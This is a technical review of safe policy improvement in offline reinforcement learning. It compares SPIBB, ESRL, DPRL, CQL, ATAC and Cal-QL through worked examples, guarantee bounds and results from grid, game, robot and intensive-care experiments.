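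Choosing positions with large predicted gains tends to favor those where the prediction is too high, which may partly explain why the advantage was missing among strong players. This selection effect can't be the whole explanation, because the predictions for weak players were too low. The simulations could not have revealed either error, because the same network supplied both the value estimates and the simulated players.

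A budget limits the number of overrides, but it doesn't make each one more reliable. Suppose the system has one override left. One move has an estimated gain of 25 points with a standard deviation of 20, and another has an estimated gain of 15 with a standard deviation of 2. The gate ranks the first move higher. If it used lower bounds one standard deviation below the means, the values would be 5 and 13, and the second move would rank higher.

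## How much recorded data justifies overruling the demonstrator?

In offline learning, the demonstrator is the behaviour policy that produced the records, and the learner has to justify every departure from it using those records alone. The simplest measure of the evidence is how often the behaviour policy took a given action in a given state, and several methods allow departures only where this count reaches a threshold. Thresholds between about 5 and 50 have worked well in experiments. The guarantees behind these methods don't rule anything out without far more data, from tens of thousands to millions of observations.

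### Keeping the old probabilities where data are scarce

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) proposed SPIBB, one of the most widely used rules of this kind. The algorithm first builds a model of the environment from the records. If they contain 40 releases of a block from a certain height and the tower stood after 30 of them, the model gives the tower a 75% chance of standing. The algorithm then counts the observations of each state-action pair. Where the count is below a threshold N, the new policy must take the action exactly as often as the behaviour policy did. The rest of the probability in each state goes to the well-observed action with the highest Q-value in the model. The algorithm then recalculates the Q-values for the new policy and reassigns the probability, repeating both steps until the policy stops changing.

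With a threshold of 50, the rule might do this in one state:

| Action | Behaviour policy | Observations | Estimated value | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 100 | 0.50 | 0% |
| B | 30% | 60 | 0.55 | 80% |
| C | 15% | 30 | 0.90 | 15% |
| D | 5% | 10 | 0.10 | 5% |

Action C has the highest estimate, but 30 observations are too few to change its probability. Action D looks bad and also keeps its probability, because SPIBB follows the demonstrator wherever data are scarce. Whichever of A and B has the higher estimate gets all of the remaining 80%, even if the gap is only 0.001. SPIBB requires a certain amount of data before departing from the demonstrator, but the data don't have to show a clear improvement.

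The records must also include alternatives to the demonstrator's usual action. If the demonstrator always took the same action in a state, SPIBB cannot choose a different one there.

A variant of SPIBB lets the new policy take uncertain actions less often than before, but never more often, so it could move D's 5% to B. The variant loses the formal guarantee, but it was both safer and better in most of the experiments of Laroche and colleagues. This is likely because a reasonable demonstrator tends to avoid bad actions, so the actions it rarely takes are more likely to be bad. When the data came from a random policy, which doesn't avoid bad actions, the strict version did slightly better.

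The main test was a grid of 25 squares in which the agent moved in its chosen direction only 75% of the time. The researchers generated 100,000 datasets and looked at the average result in the worst 1% of runs. A learner that trusted the model improved on the behaviour policy on average, but fairly often produced a disastrous policy, sometimes even from a large dataset. The behaviour policy took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data, and lucky outcomes made some of them look better than they were. SPIBB with a threshold of 20 avoided this problem and still came close to the best possible policy on large datasets.

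In randomly generated environments with a poor demonstrator, SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets, and the unrestricted learner did better even in its worst runs. With a very good demonstrator, only the two versions of SPIBB avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs.

### What the count guarantees

SPIBB's guarantee is a form of safe policy improvement. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's return falls short of the behaviour policy's by no more than

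permitted loss = (4V / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N) · log(2 · states · actions · 2^states / δ) ) − estimated improvement

Here V is the largest possible return, and the estimated improvement is the new policy's gain under the model. The factor 2^states accounts for the possible next states, as in the bound of Petrik and colleagues.

In the grid, the return cannot exceed 1 and the behaviour policy earned 0.4. With four actions, a discount factor of 0.95, a threshold of 20 and δ = 0.05, the first term of the formula, which is the permitted loss, is about 128. The learner can do at most 0.4 worse than the behaviour policy, so the guarantee rules nothing out. Reducing the permitted loss to 0.1 would take about 33 million observations of each state-action pair that the learner may change.

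A threshold of 20 may still be safe, because the proof allows for errors that all point in the harmful direction and build up at every step, which is unlikely in practice. But the evidence for small thresholds comes from experiments in which researchers could measure the new policy's true performance, and a hospital cannot do that before using the policy.

### The soft variant and its correction

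Under SPIBB, a pair with 49 observations cannot change and a pair with 50 can change completely. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* replaces this cut-off with a budget ε for each state:

Σ error(s, a) · | new probability of a − old probability of a | ≤ ε

The sum is taken over the actions, and each action's error is inversely proportional to the square root of its number of observations. Suppose action A has an error of 0.1 and action C, with a quarter as many observations, has an error of 0.2. Moving probability p from A to C then adds 0.1p + 0.2p = 0.3p to the sum, so a limit of 0.06 would let the learner move up to 20 percentage points. When data are scarce, the learner must still stay close to the behaviour policy, but it can make small changes.

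The original paper presented this method as provably safe under the assumption that the average error at the next state-action pair is less than 1/γ times the error at the current one, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.95, the next error can be only about 5% larger on average.

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, showed that this assumption fails in very simple environments. For example, a state may have one action, which leads to any of four other states with equal probability. If the data contain 100 visits to the first state, each of the others gets about 25, so the error there is about twice as large. With only two possible next states, the error is still about 41% larger. In randomly generated environments with discount factors above 0.6, they found no case in which the assumption held for every pair.

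Scholl and colleagues restored a guarantee by requiring that, in every state, the actions the new policy prefers have at least as high an average value as the old mixture of actions, assuming the behaviour policy continues afterwards. The algorithm estimates these values by averaging the returns that followed each action in the records. The original paper used values calculated from a model, even though its error formula applies to averages of independent observations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the corrected algorithm loses no more than εG / (1 − γ), where G is the largest possible size of a return.

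They tested this guarantee on a simulated boat that earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall, but has to start again if it goes over. The behaviour policy earned 29.5 and the best possible policy 43.1. The researchers set the permitted loss at 8, which would allow a return as low as 21.5, barely above the 20.7 that random actions earn. Even for this weak guarantee, SPIBB would need about two million observations per pair. (They give 1.83 million, which matches δ = 0.95 instead of their stated 0.05.)

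The corrected soft algorithm needed less data. With 5,000 recorded steps, its worst 1% of runs averaged 29.6, hardly better than the behaviour policy. With a million steps, or about 8,000 for each of the 125 state-action pairs, the worst 1% averaged 32.1. This rose to 35.4 with an error formula that accounts for how much returns vary. The bound held in every run, which suggests it is looser than necessary.

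DUIPI, which lowers each Q-value by a multiple of its estimated standard deviation, reached 38.0 with the same amount of data and gave a lower bound of 37.6. That bound is much more useful, but it is approximate because DUIPI treats the Q-values as normally distributed and ignores correlations between the estimates for different state-action pairs.

When Scholl and colleagues chose settings for performance alone, the best thresholds for SPIBB were 7 and 10. The best δ for the soft algorithms was 1, which corresponds to a guarantee with 0% confidence. The best performer in the SPIBB family was a soft version that freely reduces the probability of uncertain actions, and it has no proof of safety.

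### Getting more from each observation

A later paper, *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023), reduces the amount of data that the guarantee requires. It treats each move to a new state as a series of yes-or-no questions, starting with whether the agent went to the first possible state and, if not, whether it went to the second. Each question has a single unknown probability, so the factor 2^states disappears and the required count grows with the logarithm of the number of states. Only the proof changes, not SPIBB itself. A second version of the bound replaces a general inequality with the exact spread of a beta distribution, which describes what is known about a probability after a number of yes-or-no trials.

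In an example with 100 states and four actions, the original SPIBB formula requires about 100 million observations per state-action pair for a permitted loss of 0.1, while the two new bounds require about 21 million and 16 million. Wienhöft and colleagues call these numbers infeasible, so in their experiments they started from a practical threshold and calculated how far the new bounds could lower it for the same permitted loss. On the 25-square grid, SPIBB with the lower threshold began to improve on the behaviour policy with about half as much data.

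Knowledge of the environment can reduce the amount of data needed even further. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) considers cases in which the same unknown probability applies in many places, such as the chance of slipping on ice. If the records contain 40 steps on each of 25 icy squares, the learner can pool them and treat every square as having 1,000 observations. It only needs to know that the chance of slipping is the same on every square. If the ice is more slippery near the edge, the pooled count will overstate the evidence.

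Engelen and colleagues also remove an action before looking at any data if its best possible outcome is worse than another action's worst possible outcome. They report that their techniques together reduce the data SPIBB needs by multiple orders of magnitude. Even a thousandfold reduction from 16 million would leave 16,000 observations per state-action pair.

### Testing the improvement instead of counting

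The amount of data needed to justify a departure depends on how much better the alternative is. Suppose physicians' usual treatment is known to work for 50% of patients. If an alternative worked for 70% of the patients who received it, about 15 patients would be enough for a 95% probability that it is better, using a normal approximation. If it worked for 60%, 65 patients would be needed, and if it worked for 52%, about 1,700. A fixed minimum number of patients would be too strict in some of these cases and too lenient in others.

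Expert-supervised reinforcement learning (ESRL), the method of Sonabend-W and colleagues, adjusts to the size of the improvement by testing it directly. It applies to tasks with a fixed number of decisions, and works as follows:

1. Draw many possible models of the environment from the posterior distribution, which combines a prior with the records.
2. Starting from the last decision and working backwards, calculate every action's Q-value in each model, assuming that ESRL makes the later decisions.
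3. Let each model in the first half of the sample vote for its best action. The most popular action becomes the proposal.
4. In the second half, find the share of models in which the proposal is no better than the physicians' usual action.
5. Depart if this share is below α. Otherwise keep the usual action.

With 500 models and α = 0.05, the proposal must be better than the physicians' action in at least 238 of the 250 models in the second half. Each model scores both actions, so the test accounts for correlation between their estimated values. When an action is rare in the records, its estimated value varies widely from model to model, so the proposal usually fails and the physicians' action is kept.

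Splitting the sample of models protects less well than testing a proposal on separate patients, because both halves come from a posterior based on the same records. The split stops the random draw of models from favouring the proposal, but a lucky run of patients in those records would still affect both halves.

ESRL's theorem bounds its expected regret, the total reward it loses compared with an ideal version of the same rule that uses the true environment. The theorem doesn't establish how ESRL performs relative to the physicians. The level α applies to each decision separately, so it doesn't limit the chance that the whole policy is worse than theirs.

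Sonabend-W and colleagues first tested ESRL on Riverswim, a simulated river with six positions. Swimming left always works and earns a tiny reward at the left end, while swimming right can fail but leads to a much larger reward. The demonstrator was a well-trained swimmer that sometimes acted at random. In one position, the average Q-values wrongly favoured swimming left, but they were too uncertain for the test to overrule the swimmer's choice to go right. With 200 recorded attempts, ESRL did well whether the swimmer acted at random often or rarely. Copying the swimmer also did well, so the experiment gives stronger evidence that the test prevents bad departures than that it finds good ones.

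The second test used hospital records of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can cause organ failure. The dataset had 12,991 episodes of ten decisions each, made four hours apart. Each action was one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers grouped the patients' conditions into 1,000 states and based the reward on a standard score of organ failure. They trained on 80% of the episodes, which gave an average of only about four observations per state-action pair.

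ESRL hardly departed from the physicians' decisions, and its estimated value was close to theirs. Most of the alternatives departed more freely and had lower estimated values. In some common situations there was enough evidence to depart even at α = 0.01. Sonabend-W and colleagues conclude that the data do not support doing better than the physicians. That is a reasonable judgement about these records, but rarely finding an improvement with four observations per pair is weak evidence that no better treatments exist.

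### Deferring outside a few decision points

Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, combine a count with a comparison of estimates. Their method, Decision Points RL (DPRL), considers an action in a given state only if

- the records contain it at least N times, and
- the average return after it is at least as high as the average return from that state overall.

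If no action qualifies, DPRL outputs "DEFER" and leaves the decision to the clinician or other demonstrator. DPRL treats states with a qualifying action as decision points and plans across them to choose the best qualifying action, using returns from all the recorded steps in between, including those in rarely visited states.

Within a state, SPIBB keeps some probability on every uncertain action, so it needs the behaviour policy's probabilities. DPRL either recommends one action or hands over the whole decision, so it can train without them. This matters in hospitals, where nobody can write down the probabilities with which doctors choose treatments. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* estimates them from the data, proves a guarantee relative to the true behaviour policy and reports little loss of performance. But Sharma and colleagues found, on their own grid, that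 estimated probabilities made SPIBB's worst results considerably worse.

DPRL's second condition compares point estimates. If patients in some state have an average return of 0.60, and the 80 who received a certain treatment averaged 0.62, the treatment qualifies at N = 50. But if returns have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average for 80 patients has a standard error of about 0.034, so a lead of 0.02 could easily be chance. The learner follows the demonstrator when there are too few observations, but once there are enough, it overrules the demonstrator even if the difference between the estimates is negligible.

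DPRL's guarantee is simpler than SPIBB's. With probability at least 1 − δ,

permitted loss = (V / (1 − γ)) · √( (1/N) · log(C / δ) )

where C is the number of state-action pairs that reach the threshold. The bound doesn't depend on the total number of states, so adding rarely visited states doesn't weaken it.

Take a largest possible value of 1, a discount factor of 0.9, a threshold of 50, 100 qualifying pairs and δ = 0.05. The logarithm of 100/0.05 is 7.6. Dividing by 50 and taking the square root gives 0.39, and dividing by 1 − γ gives a permitted loss of about 3.9. Returns here lie between 0 and 1, so no policy could lose more than 1. Reducing the permitted loss to 0.1 would take about 76,000 observations per pair. (The last line of the proof has 2N in place of N, which would change these figures to 2.8 and 38,000.)

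The bound is still much tighter than SPIBB's. The table again uses the example with 100 states and four actions, a largest return of 1, a discount factor of 0.95, a δ of 0.1 and a permitted loss of 0.1. It leaves out any estimated improvement.

| Bound | Observations needed per pair |
|---|---|
| SPIBB, original | 100 million |
| SPIBB, first bound of Wienhöft and colleagues | 21 million |
| SPIBB, second bound of Wienhöft and colleagues | 16 million |
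| DPRL, if all 400 pairs qualify | 330,000 |

DPRL needs less data than SPIBB, partly because its proof depends only on the average return from taking each action and then following the behaviour policy, which is one number per state-action pair. SPIBB's proof has to cover a full model of what happens after each action.

DPRL's bound could be tightened if the new policy often defers to the clinicians. In the example with a threshold of 50, the average loss from one departure is at most 0.39, and dividing by 1 − γ allows for a departure at every step. If the new policy departed on only 5% of steps, weighted by the discount factor, the same argument would limit the loss to about 0.19. But that percentage has to hold once the new policy is in use, and the records show only how often clinicians reached the decision points.

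### DPRL in a grid, in games and in intensive care

Sharma and colleagues tested DPRL on a 100-square grid with a "careless" expert that acted perfectly except in a few squares, where it chose the worst action 90% of the time. Across 500 random datasets, DPRL matched the other methods' average results and did better than they did in the worst runs. The best threshold was 20. The expert took a better action at most 10% of the time in the squares where it went wrong, so reaching that threshold would take at least 200 visits to such a square on average. Raising the threshold made the policy safer but lowered its average return. This environment suits DPRL because the expert's mistakes are serious, systematic and confined to a few places.

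In five Atari video games, states were too varied to count exactly, so DPRL counted similar states within a set distance. It learned good policies from 100,000 recorded steps in each game, although the demonstrator often acted badly. The paper's main text describes a player that took the worst action half the time, while the appendix describes an even mixture of a fully trained and a partly trained player. The best threshold was 5 in every game.

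The last test used intensive-care records of patients with hypotension, or dangerously low blood pressure. The learner chose among 16 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. With a threshold of 50, DPRL deferred to the clinicians more than 95% of the time, and it was the only method with a higher estimated value than the clinicians' own decisions. Sharma and colleagues point out that a doctor could review so few recommendations fairly quickly.

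The count of 50 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 50 similar observations could come from only a few patients. The proof uses at most one observation per patient for each count, but the researchers included all nearby observations to make the estimates less noisy. The training data held about 29,000 steps from 500 patients, an average of 58 per patient. The version of the guarantee for continuous states also adds a penalty for differences between neighbouring states, and nobody knows how large those differences are for real patients.

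### What estimates from clinical records can show

Both hospital studies evaluated a new policy without using it to treat anyone. They relied on off-policy evaluation, which uses records of other people's decisions to estimate how a policy would have performed. One approach gives more weight to recorded histories that the new policy would have been likely to produce. If, at each of ten decisions, the policy recommends a treatment that physicians chose 20% of the time, only about one history in ten million will match it throughout, and the sepsis dataset had fewer than 13,000 histories.

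Deferral greatly reduces this problem, because decisions left to the clinicians need no reweighting. At 58 steps per patient, a policy that defers 95% of the time makes about three recommendations. If clinicians chose the recommended treatment 20% of the time at each of those steps, about one history in 125 would match all three. An estimate for DPRL therefore uses more data than an estimate for a policy that often departs from the clinicians' choices, though still not much.

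Sharma and colleagues used a doubly robust estimate, which combines reweighting with a model of future returns. With enough data, it is accurate if either the model of the clinicians' choices or the model of returns is correct, but they expected both to be imperfect in parts of the data. Sonabend-W and colleagues add that such estimates can still be unreliable in complex settings because only a few histories contribute to them.

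ESRL instead runs the new policy in models drawn from the posterior, which gives a range of plausible values as well as an average. On small datasets in Riverswim, where the researchers could check the true value, this was more accurate than reweighting. They could not check it for sepsis. When a treatment is rare in the records, its estimated value depends heavily on the prior, so the low scores of policies that departed from the demonstrator more often may partly reflect the prior.

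These estimates can help reject a policy that looks clearly harmful, or choose one worth studying further. They are most credible when the policy stays close to what clinicians already do and recommends only treatments that many similar patients received. They cannot establish what a rarely used treatment would do, or correct for information that clinicians acted on but did not record. They also measure only the chosen reward, such as an organ-failure score, which can improve without patients living longer.

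Sharma and colleagues suggest a silent trial as another way to evaluate a policy. The system would make recommendations for current patients without affecting their care. The trial would show how often clinicians disagree with the system and let them examine those cases. But when clinicians choose a different treatment, we still don't know how the recommended one would have turned out.

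## Does conservative Q-learning supply the confidence needed?

Exact counts help little when states rarely repeat. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced conservative Q-learning (CQL), which trains the critic, without counts or a test, to give low scores to actions that are rare in the records. This makes the learner less likely to choose them.

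### How the penalty works

An ordinary critic minimises the Bellman error, the squared gap between Q(s, a) and its training target. CQL adds another term to the loss:

loss = α · (average Q of the learner's actions − average Q of the recorded actions) + ½ · average of (Q(s, a) − target)²

Here α is the weight on a new penalty term, whereas in the earlier tests it was an error rate. The penalty lowers the scores of actions the learner favours and raises the scores of actions in the data.

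With a finite list of states and actions, the minimum has an exact formula. Let π(a) be the learner's probability of taking action a in some state, and b(a) the action's share of the records there. Setting the derivative to zero gives

α · (π(a) − b(a)) + b(a) · (Q(a) − target) = 0

Q(a) = target − α · (π(a)/b(a) − 1)

An action therefore loses value if the learner takes it more often than the demonstrator did, and gains value if the learner takes it less often. With α = 0.1, this might happen:

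| Action | Share of records | Learner's probability | Target | CQL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| B | 10% | 80% | 0.65 | −0.05 |

B was ahead by 0.05, and now A, the demonstrator's usual action, is ahead by 0.73. Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL widens the gap in this direction whenever α is large enough.

The penalty shrinks as the learner moves back towards A. For a finite list of states and actions, Kumar and colleagues show that the policy with the highest CQL value is the one that maximises

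estimated return − (α / (1 − γ)) · average of D, where D = Σ π(a)²/b(a) − 1

D is zero if the learner copies the recorded frequencies and grows as it moves away from them. If the example is a single decision, the best policy takes B 12.25% of the time, compared with the demonstrator's 10%. With α = 0.01 this rises to 32.5%, and with α at 0.0025 or below the learner always takes B. (The practical algorithm alternates between updating the critic and the actor, so it may not reach exactly this policy.)

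When the evidence is unclear, a large α keeps the learner close to the demonstrator's mixture of actions. But the learner still shifts slightly towards B, even if B's lead of 0.05 is pure noise.

### What the theorems guarantee

CQL's theorem gives a lower bound on the average value under the learner's policy, not on every Q-value. In the example, that average is 0.10, well below the 0.64 that the targets imply, but A's score of 0.68 is above its target of 0.60.

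With limited data, this bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ if α is large enough. The required α is inversely proportional to D, so it grows without limit as the learner approaches the demonstrator's policy.

Leaving out the term that raises the Q-values of recorded actions would give a lower bound on every Q-value. In the example, this change would reduce both scores by another 0.1, so the ranking would stay the same, but the estimates would be lower than necessary. On one dataset for a simulated hopping robot, Kumar and colleagues found that CQL underestimated the return by 43, while the version without this term underestimated it by 151.

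A second theorem concerns safe policy improvement. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's return falls short of the estimated behaviour policy's by no more than

ζ = 2 · (C₁/(1 − γ) + γRC₂/(1 − γ)²) · average of √(actions · (D + 1) / n) − estimated improvement

Here n is the number of records in a state and R is the largest reward. C₁ and C₂ describe how quickly estimates of rewards and next states become accurate, and they grow as δ shrinks.

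The theorem compares the learner with the behaviour policy estimated from the data. If doctors give a treatment to half of the patients in some state, but three of the four records for that state happen to include it, the theorem compares the learner with a policy that gives it 75% of the time. The analysis also assumes that every action appears in the records for every state.

The margin can be very loose. Suppose the example has yes-or-no outcomes, δ is 0.05, and C₁ comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average. With 1,000 records and α = 0.1, the margin ζ is about 0.13. This policy takes B only 2.25 percentage points more often than the demonstrator, so it cannot do worse than the demonstrator by more than 0.0225. Even a learner that copied the demonstrator exactly would get a margin of about 0.13.

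The theorem establishes an improvement only when ζ falls to zero. If the estimates stayed at 0.60 and 0.65, reaching zero would take about 14 million records with α = 0.1, but about 87,000 with α = 0.0025. The smaller weight requires less data because the learner departs fully, which makes the improvement larger. A one-sided 95% test of the difference between A and B would require only about 2,750 records.

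### Why the penalty weight is not a confidence level

In both theorems, δ sets the confidence level, and α is a separate quantity. The size of CQL's penalty depends on how far the learner departs from the recorded frequencies. When there is no approximation error, *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies the resulting underestimate as a chi-squared distance between the learner's policy and the policy that produced the data.

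This distance doesn't depend on the amount of data. If A appears 9 times and B once, the penalty on B in the example is 0.7. If A appears 9,000 times and B 1,000 times, the penalty is still 0.7, although the standard error of B's average return would be about 32 times smaller.

CQL's penalty, like the comparison in CCGE, is sensitive to the scale of the rewards, so a designer who rescales the rewards also has to rescale α. A 95% confidence level would not need to be adjusted.

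In practice, researchers choose α in other ways. Kumar and colleagues used fixed values between 0.5 and 4 for Atari games. For simulated robots, their algorithm adjusted α, increasing it whenever the gap between the two averages in the penalty exceeded a set threshold. In Sharma and colleagues' Atari experiments, the best α ranged from 0.0001 to 0.1, depending on the game.

Kumar and colleagues suggest a variant that divides the penalty by the number of observations. Since sampling error shrinks only with the square root of that number, α would have to grow with the data to preserve the lower bound. Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022) address the problem more directly in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their critic takes a confidence level as an input and learns conservative values for many levels at once, so the agent can change the level while it operates,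 based on what it has observed.

### Penalties based on disagreement

An ensemble penalty depends on how much the critics disagree about an action's value, whereas CQL's penalty depends on how much more often the learner chooses the action than the demonstrator did. Suppose the demonstrator took an action in only 1% of a million recorded cases. The critics can agree closely on its value, so the ensemble penalty would be small, but CQL would still penalise the learner heavily for choosing it often. If the action never appears in the records, the critics may agree on a wrong value. The ensemble penalty would again be small, but CQL would push the action's score down.

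Such mistakes can be very large. On the same hopping dataset, Kumar and colleagues found that the lower of two critics' scores overestimated the return by about 3.7 million. The lowest of 20 critics' scores still overestimated it by about 24,000. An offline learner cannot correct such errors by trying the action.

Other methods apply the penalty to a learned model of the environment. MOPO and MOReL train several models on the records and use the models' uncertainty to limit how far the learner relies on them. *COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) tested MOPO's uncertainty measure on two tasks where the learner had to act differently from the behaviour policy, and found that the measure predicted the models' actual errors poorly.

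COMBO, their own method, applies a CQL-style penalty to situations generated by a learned model. In one task, the records came from a simulated cheetah learning to run, but the new goal was to jump. COMBO scored 5,309, MOPO 4,017, MOReL 3,229 and CQL 741. MOPO and MOReL, the two ensemble methods, did far better than CQL despite their inaccurate uncertainty estimates. A penalty on distance from the demonstrator does the most harm in tasks like this, because the learner has to depart a long way to succeed.

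### The worst case for the learner's advantage

ATAC, the algorithm in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trains the critic to make the learner look as bad as possible compared with the behaviour policy, while still fitting the data. With f as the critic and a as the recorded action, the two networks have these aims:

- critic: minimise the average of f(s, π(s)) − f(s, a), plus β times the Bellman error
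- actor: maximise the average of f(s, π(s)) − f(s, a)

The difference f(s, π(s)) − f(s, a) is that critic's estimate of the learner's advantage over the behaviour policy. Uncertainty that affects both actions equally cancels out, as it does in the test on the difference.

The paper proves that the resulting policy is no worse than the behaviour policy for any β of zero or more. The true Q-function has no Bellman error, so the critic can always choose it. The critic's worst case therefore never exceeds the learner's true advantage. A learner that copies the behaviour policy has an advantage of zero under every critic. Since the actor chooses the policy with the best worst case, that worst case is at least zero, and so is the true advantage.

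This proof requires a critic that can represent the true Q-function of every policy and an actor that can represent the behaviour policy. It also doesn't account for sampling error, so β, like α, is not a confidence level. When β is zero, the rewards have no effect on the critic, and increasing β makes the critic fit the data more closely. In one experiment, ATAC outperformed the behaviour policy with β from 0.01 to 10. A version that was pessimistic about the learner's total return outperformed it only within a narrow range of β.

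CQL has a similar property when the numbers of states and actions are finite. Its penalty is zero for a policy that copies the data, so the policy CQL selects never has a lower *estimated* return than the demonstrator, whatever the penalty's weight. With limited data, that estimate may be wrong.

### Too much pessimism

Very low value estimates can make a learner switch to a worse action when it moves from recorded data to acting in the world. Suppose its best action is worth 0.65 but CQL scores it at 0.10. The learner then tries a poor action worth 0.30, and the critic learns that value from experience. The poor action now looks better, so the learner switches to it.

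*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) reports that CQL's performance on a pick-and-place task with camera images dropped when online training began and recovered only as its Q-values rose to a realistic scale.

Their remedy, calibrated Q-learning, stops lowering a score once it reaches the value of a reference policy, usually the behaviour policy. It replaces the first average in CQL's penalty with

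average of max( Q(s, learner's action), V(s) )

where V(s) is the reference policy's value, which can come directly from recorded returns. In the two-action example V is 0.605, so B's score stops falling there and A's lead shrinks from 0.73 to 0.07. A new action worth 0.30 no longer looks attractive. Cal-QL outperformed earlier methods on 9 of 11 tasks.

Nakamoto and colleagues call a critic calibrated if its estimate of the learner's value is at least the reference policy's value, V(s), in every recorded state. This requirement makes sense if the learner is at least as good as the reference policy. If the learner is worse, a calibrated estimate is too high. Cal-QL therefore helps a learner keep an improvement it has already made, but it cannot establish that the learner has improved on the demonstrator.

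More recent papers report that the problem persists. *Rainbow-DemoRL* (2026) notes that CQL's severe underestimates delay online learning, and *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) warns that even Cal-QL can lose what it learned from the records.

### Two environments that challenge pessimism

Sharma and colleagues use two small environments to argue for DPRL, their method that departs only at well-observed decision points. In the first, one action leads to a "forest" of many rarely visited states with good outcomes, and another leads to a similar forest with bad ones. The demonstrator usually takes a third, mediocre route. They argue that a pessimistic learner avoids the good forest because each state in it is rare, although the records as a whole show that this forest is better.

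Suppose the records contain 100 trips into the good forest, spread over 50 states with two visits each. Returns average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the usual route reliably earns 0.50. The average over all 100 trips has a standard error of only 0.02, because random errors partly cancel. But a learner that subtracts k standard errors in each forest state lowers every estimate by 0.14k, and averaging over the 50 states doesn't reduce this penalty.

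The criticism doesn't hold in this example if the penalty weight k is below about 1.4. With k = 1, the good forest is worth 0.56 and the learner enters it, but with k = 1.64 it is worth 0.47 and the learner stays on the usual route. A small k gives less protection, though, if some states in the bad forest look good by luck. PQI, the pessimistic method that Sharma and colleagues tested, uses a minimum data density, and they warn that lowering it may let the learner take the risky action. In their experiments, PQI did badly in the worst 5% of runs, even with fairly large datasets.

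In the second environment, one of the ten actions is best, one is mediocre but common in the data, and eight are very bad. Sharma and colleagues argue that CQL chooses the common action if CQL's penalty is high and a very bad one if the penalty is low.

This claim can be checked with the penalised objective that Kumar and colleagues derived. Suppose there are 400 records. The common action, worth 0.5, appears 320 times, and the best action, worth 1, appears 40 times. Each bad action is worth −1 and appears 5 times. All the estimates are correct except that one bad action has averaged 1.5 by luck. The best policy under each weight would be:

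| α | Lucky bad action | Best action | Common action | True average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 100% | 0% | 0% | −1.00 |
| 0.031 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 7% | 33% | 60% | 0.55 |
| 1 | 2% | 13% | 83% | 0.50 |
| Demonstrator | 1% | 10% | 80% | 0.40 |

The other bad actions account for the remaining probability. At both extremes of the weight, the learner behaves much as Sharma and colleagues describe, but at weights in between it mostly chooses the best action or otherwise improves on the demonstrator. The criticism therefore does not hold for every weight.

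The claim is true in the weaker sense that no weight makes CQL choose the best action every time, because any weight low enough to allow a large departure also allows CQL to choose the lucky bad action. DPRL with a threshold of 20 would always choose the best action here. If the best action appeared only 5 times, as the lucky bad one did, CQL would make the bad action more likely than the best one at every weight. Choosing a good weight is also hard because someone who has only the records can't see the last column of the table.

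### CQL and plain imitation

If the demonstrations are uniformly good, a learner may gain little from CQL over simply copying them. The 2020 results of Kumar and colleagues fit this. They used three simulated robots, with scores on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance:

| Robot | Expert data: imitation | Expert data: CQL | Random and expert data: imitation | Random and expert data: CQL |
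|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 107.0 | 104.8 | 1.3 | 92.5 |
| Hopper | 109.0 | 109.9 | 10.1 | 110.5 |
| Walker | 125.7 | 153.9 | 0.7 | 91.1 |

On expert data, CQL clearly outperformed plain imitation only for the walker. On mixed data it did far better for all three robots, because it can use rewards, which plain imitation ignores, to identify the recordings worth following. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* found that CQL's scores fell as the share of random data rose in two such mixtures. This fits how the penalty works, since the expert's actions become rarer and so are penalized more.

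Results with human demonstrations were less consistent. For a robot hand turning a pen, two versions of CQL scored 37.5 and 55.8, compared with 34.4 for imitation. On a second dataset for the same task, imitation scored 56.9, compared with about 40 for CQL.

Direct comparisons from 2025 and 2026 are scarce. The most favourable to CQL is *From Imitation to Optimization* (2025), an autonomous driving study in which CQL succeeded 3.1 times as often as the best imitation model and had a collision rate 7.6 times lower. The CQL system also used filtered data and a custom reward, and the result doesn't show separately what happens when demonstrations are good. In *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025), CQL learned from a flawed controller. It improved fastest at first but never learned to escape a situation that trapped the car.

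Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence on a related question, whether training a critic on expert recordings helps a learner that already has a good imitation policy. In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, they compared pretrained critics with randomly initialised ones on six robot manipulation tasks. Pretraining gave little or no lasting benefit and sometimes slowed learning. They attribute this to the pretrained critic estimating values for the imitation policy, when the learner needs values for the better policy it is moving towards. Their main comparison used ordinary critic training, so it doesn't show that CQL or Cal-QL would fail in the same way. But it weakens the case for assuming that a critic trained on good demonstrations will indicate when to depart from them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general guide to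 the field, recommends plain imitation as the first baseline in any offline study.

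## Can the guarantee cover total performance instead of each action?

Hypothesis tests and count thresholds usually judge departures one state at a time, which wastes evidence when many small improvements add up. Suppose the records provide 40 independent estimates of the gain from departing in each of 100 states, and the estimates in every state average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Within one state, the standard error is 0.079 and the one-sided 95% lower bound is about −0.08, so the learner never departs. Pooling all 4,000 estimates reduces the standard error to 0.0079 and raises the lower bound to 0.037. Departing in all 100 states is therefore very probably an improvement overall, although no single departure passes the test.

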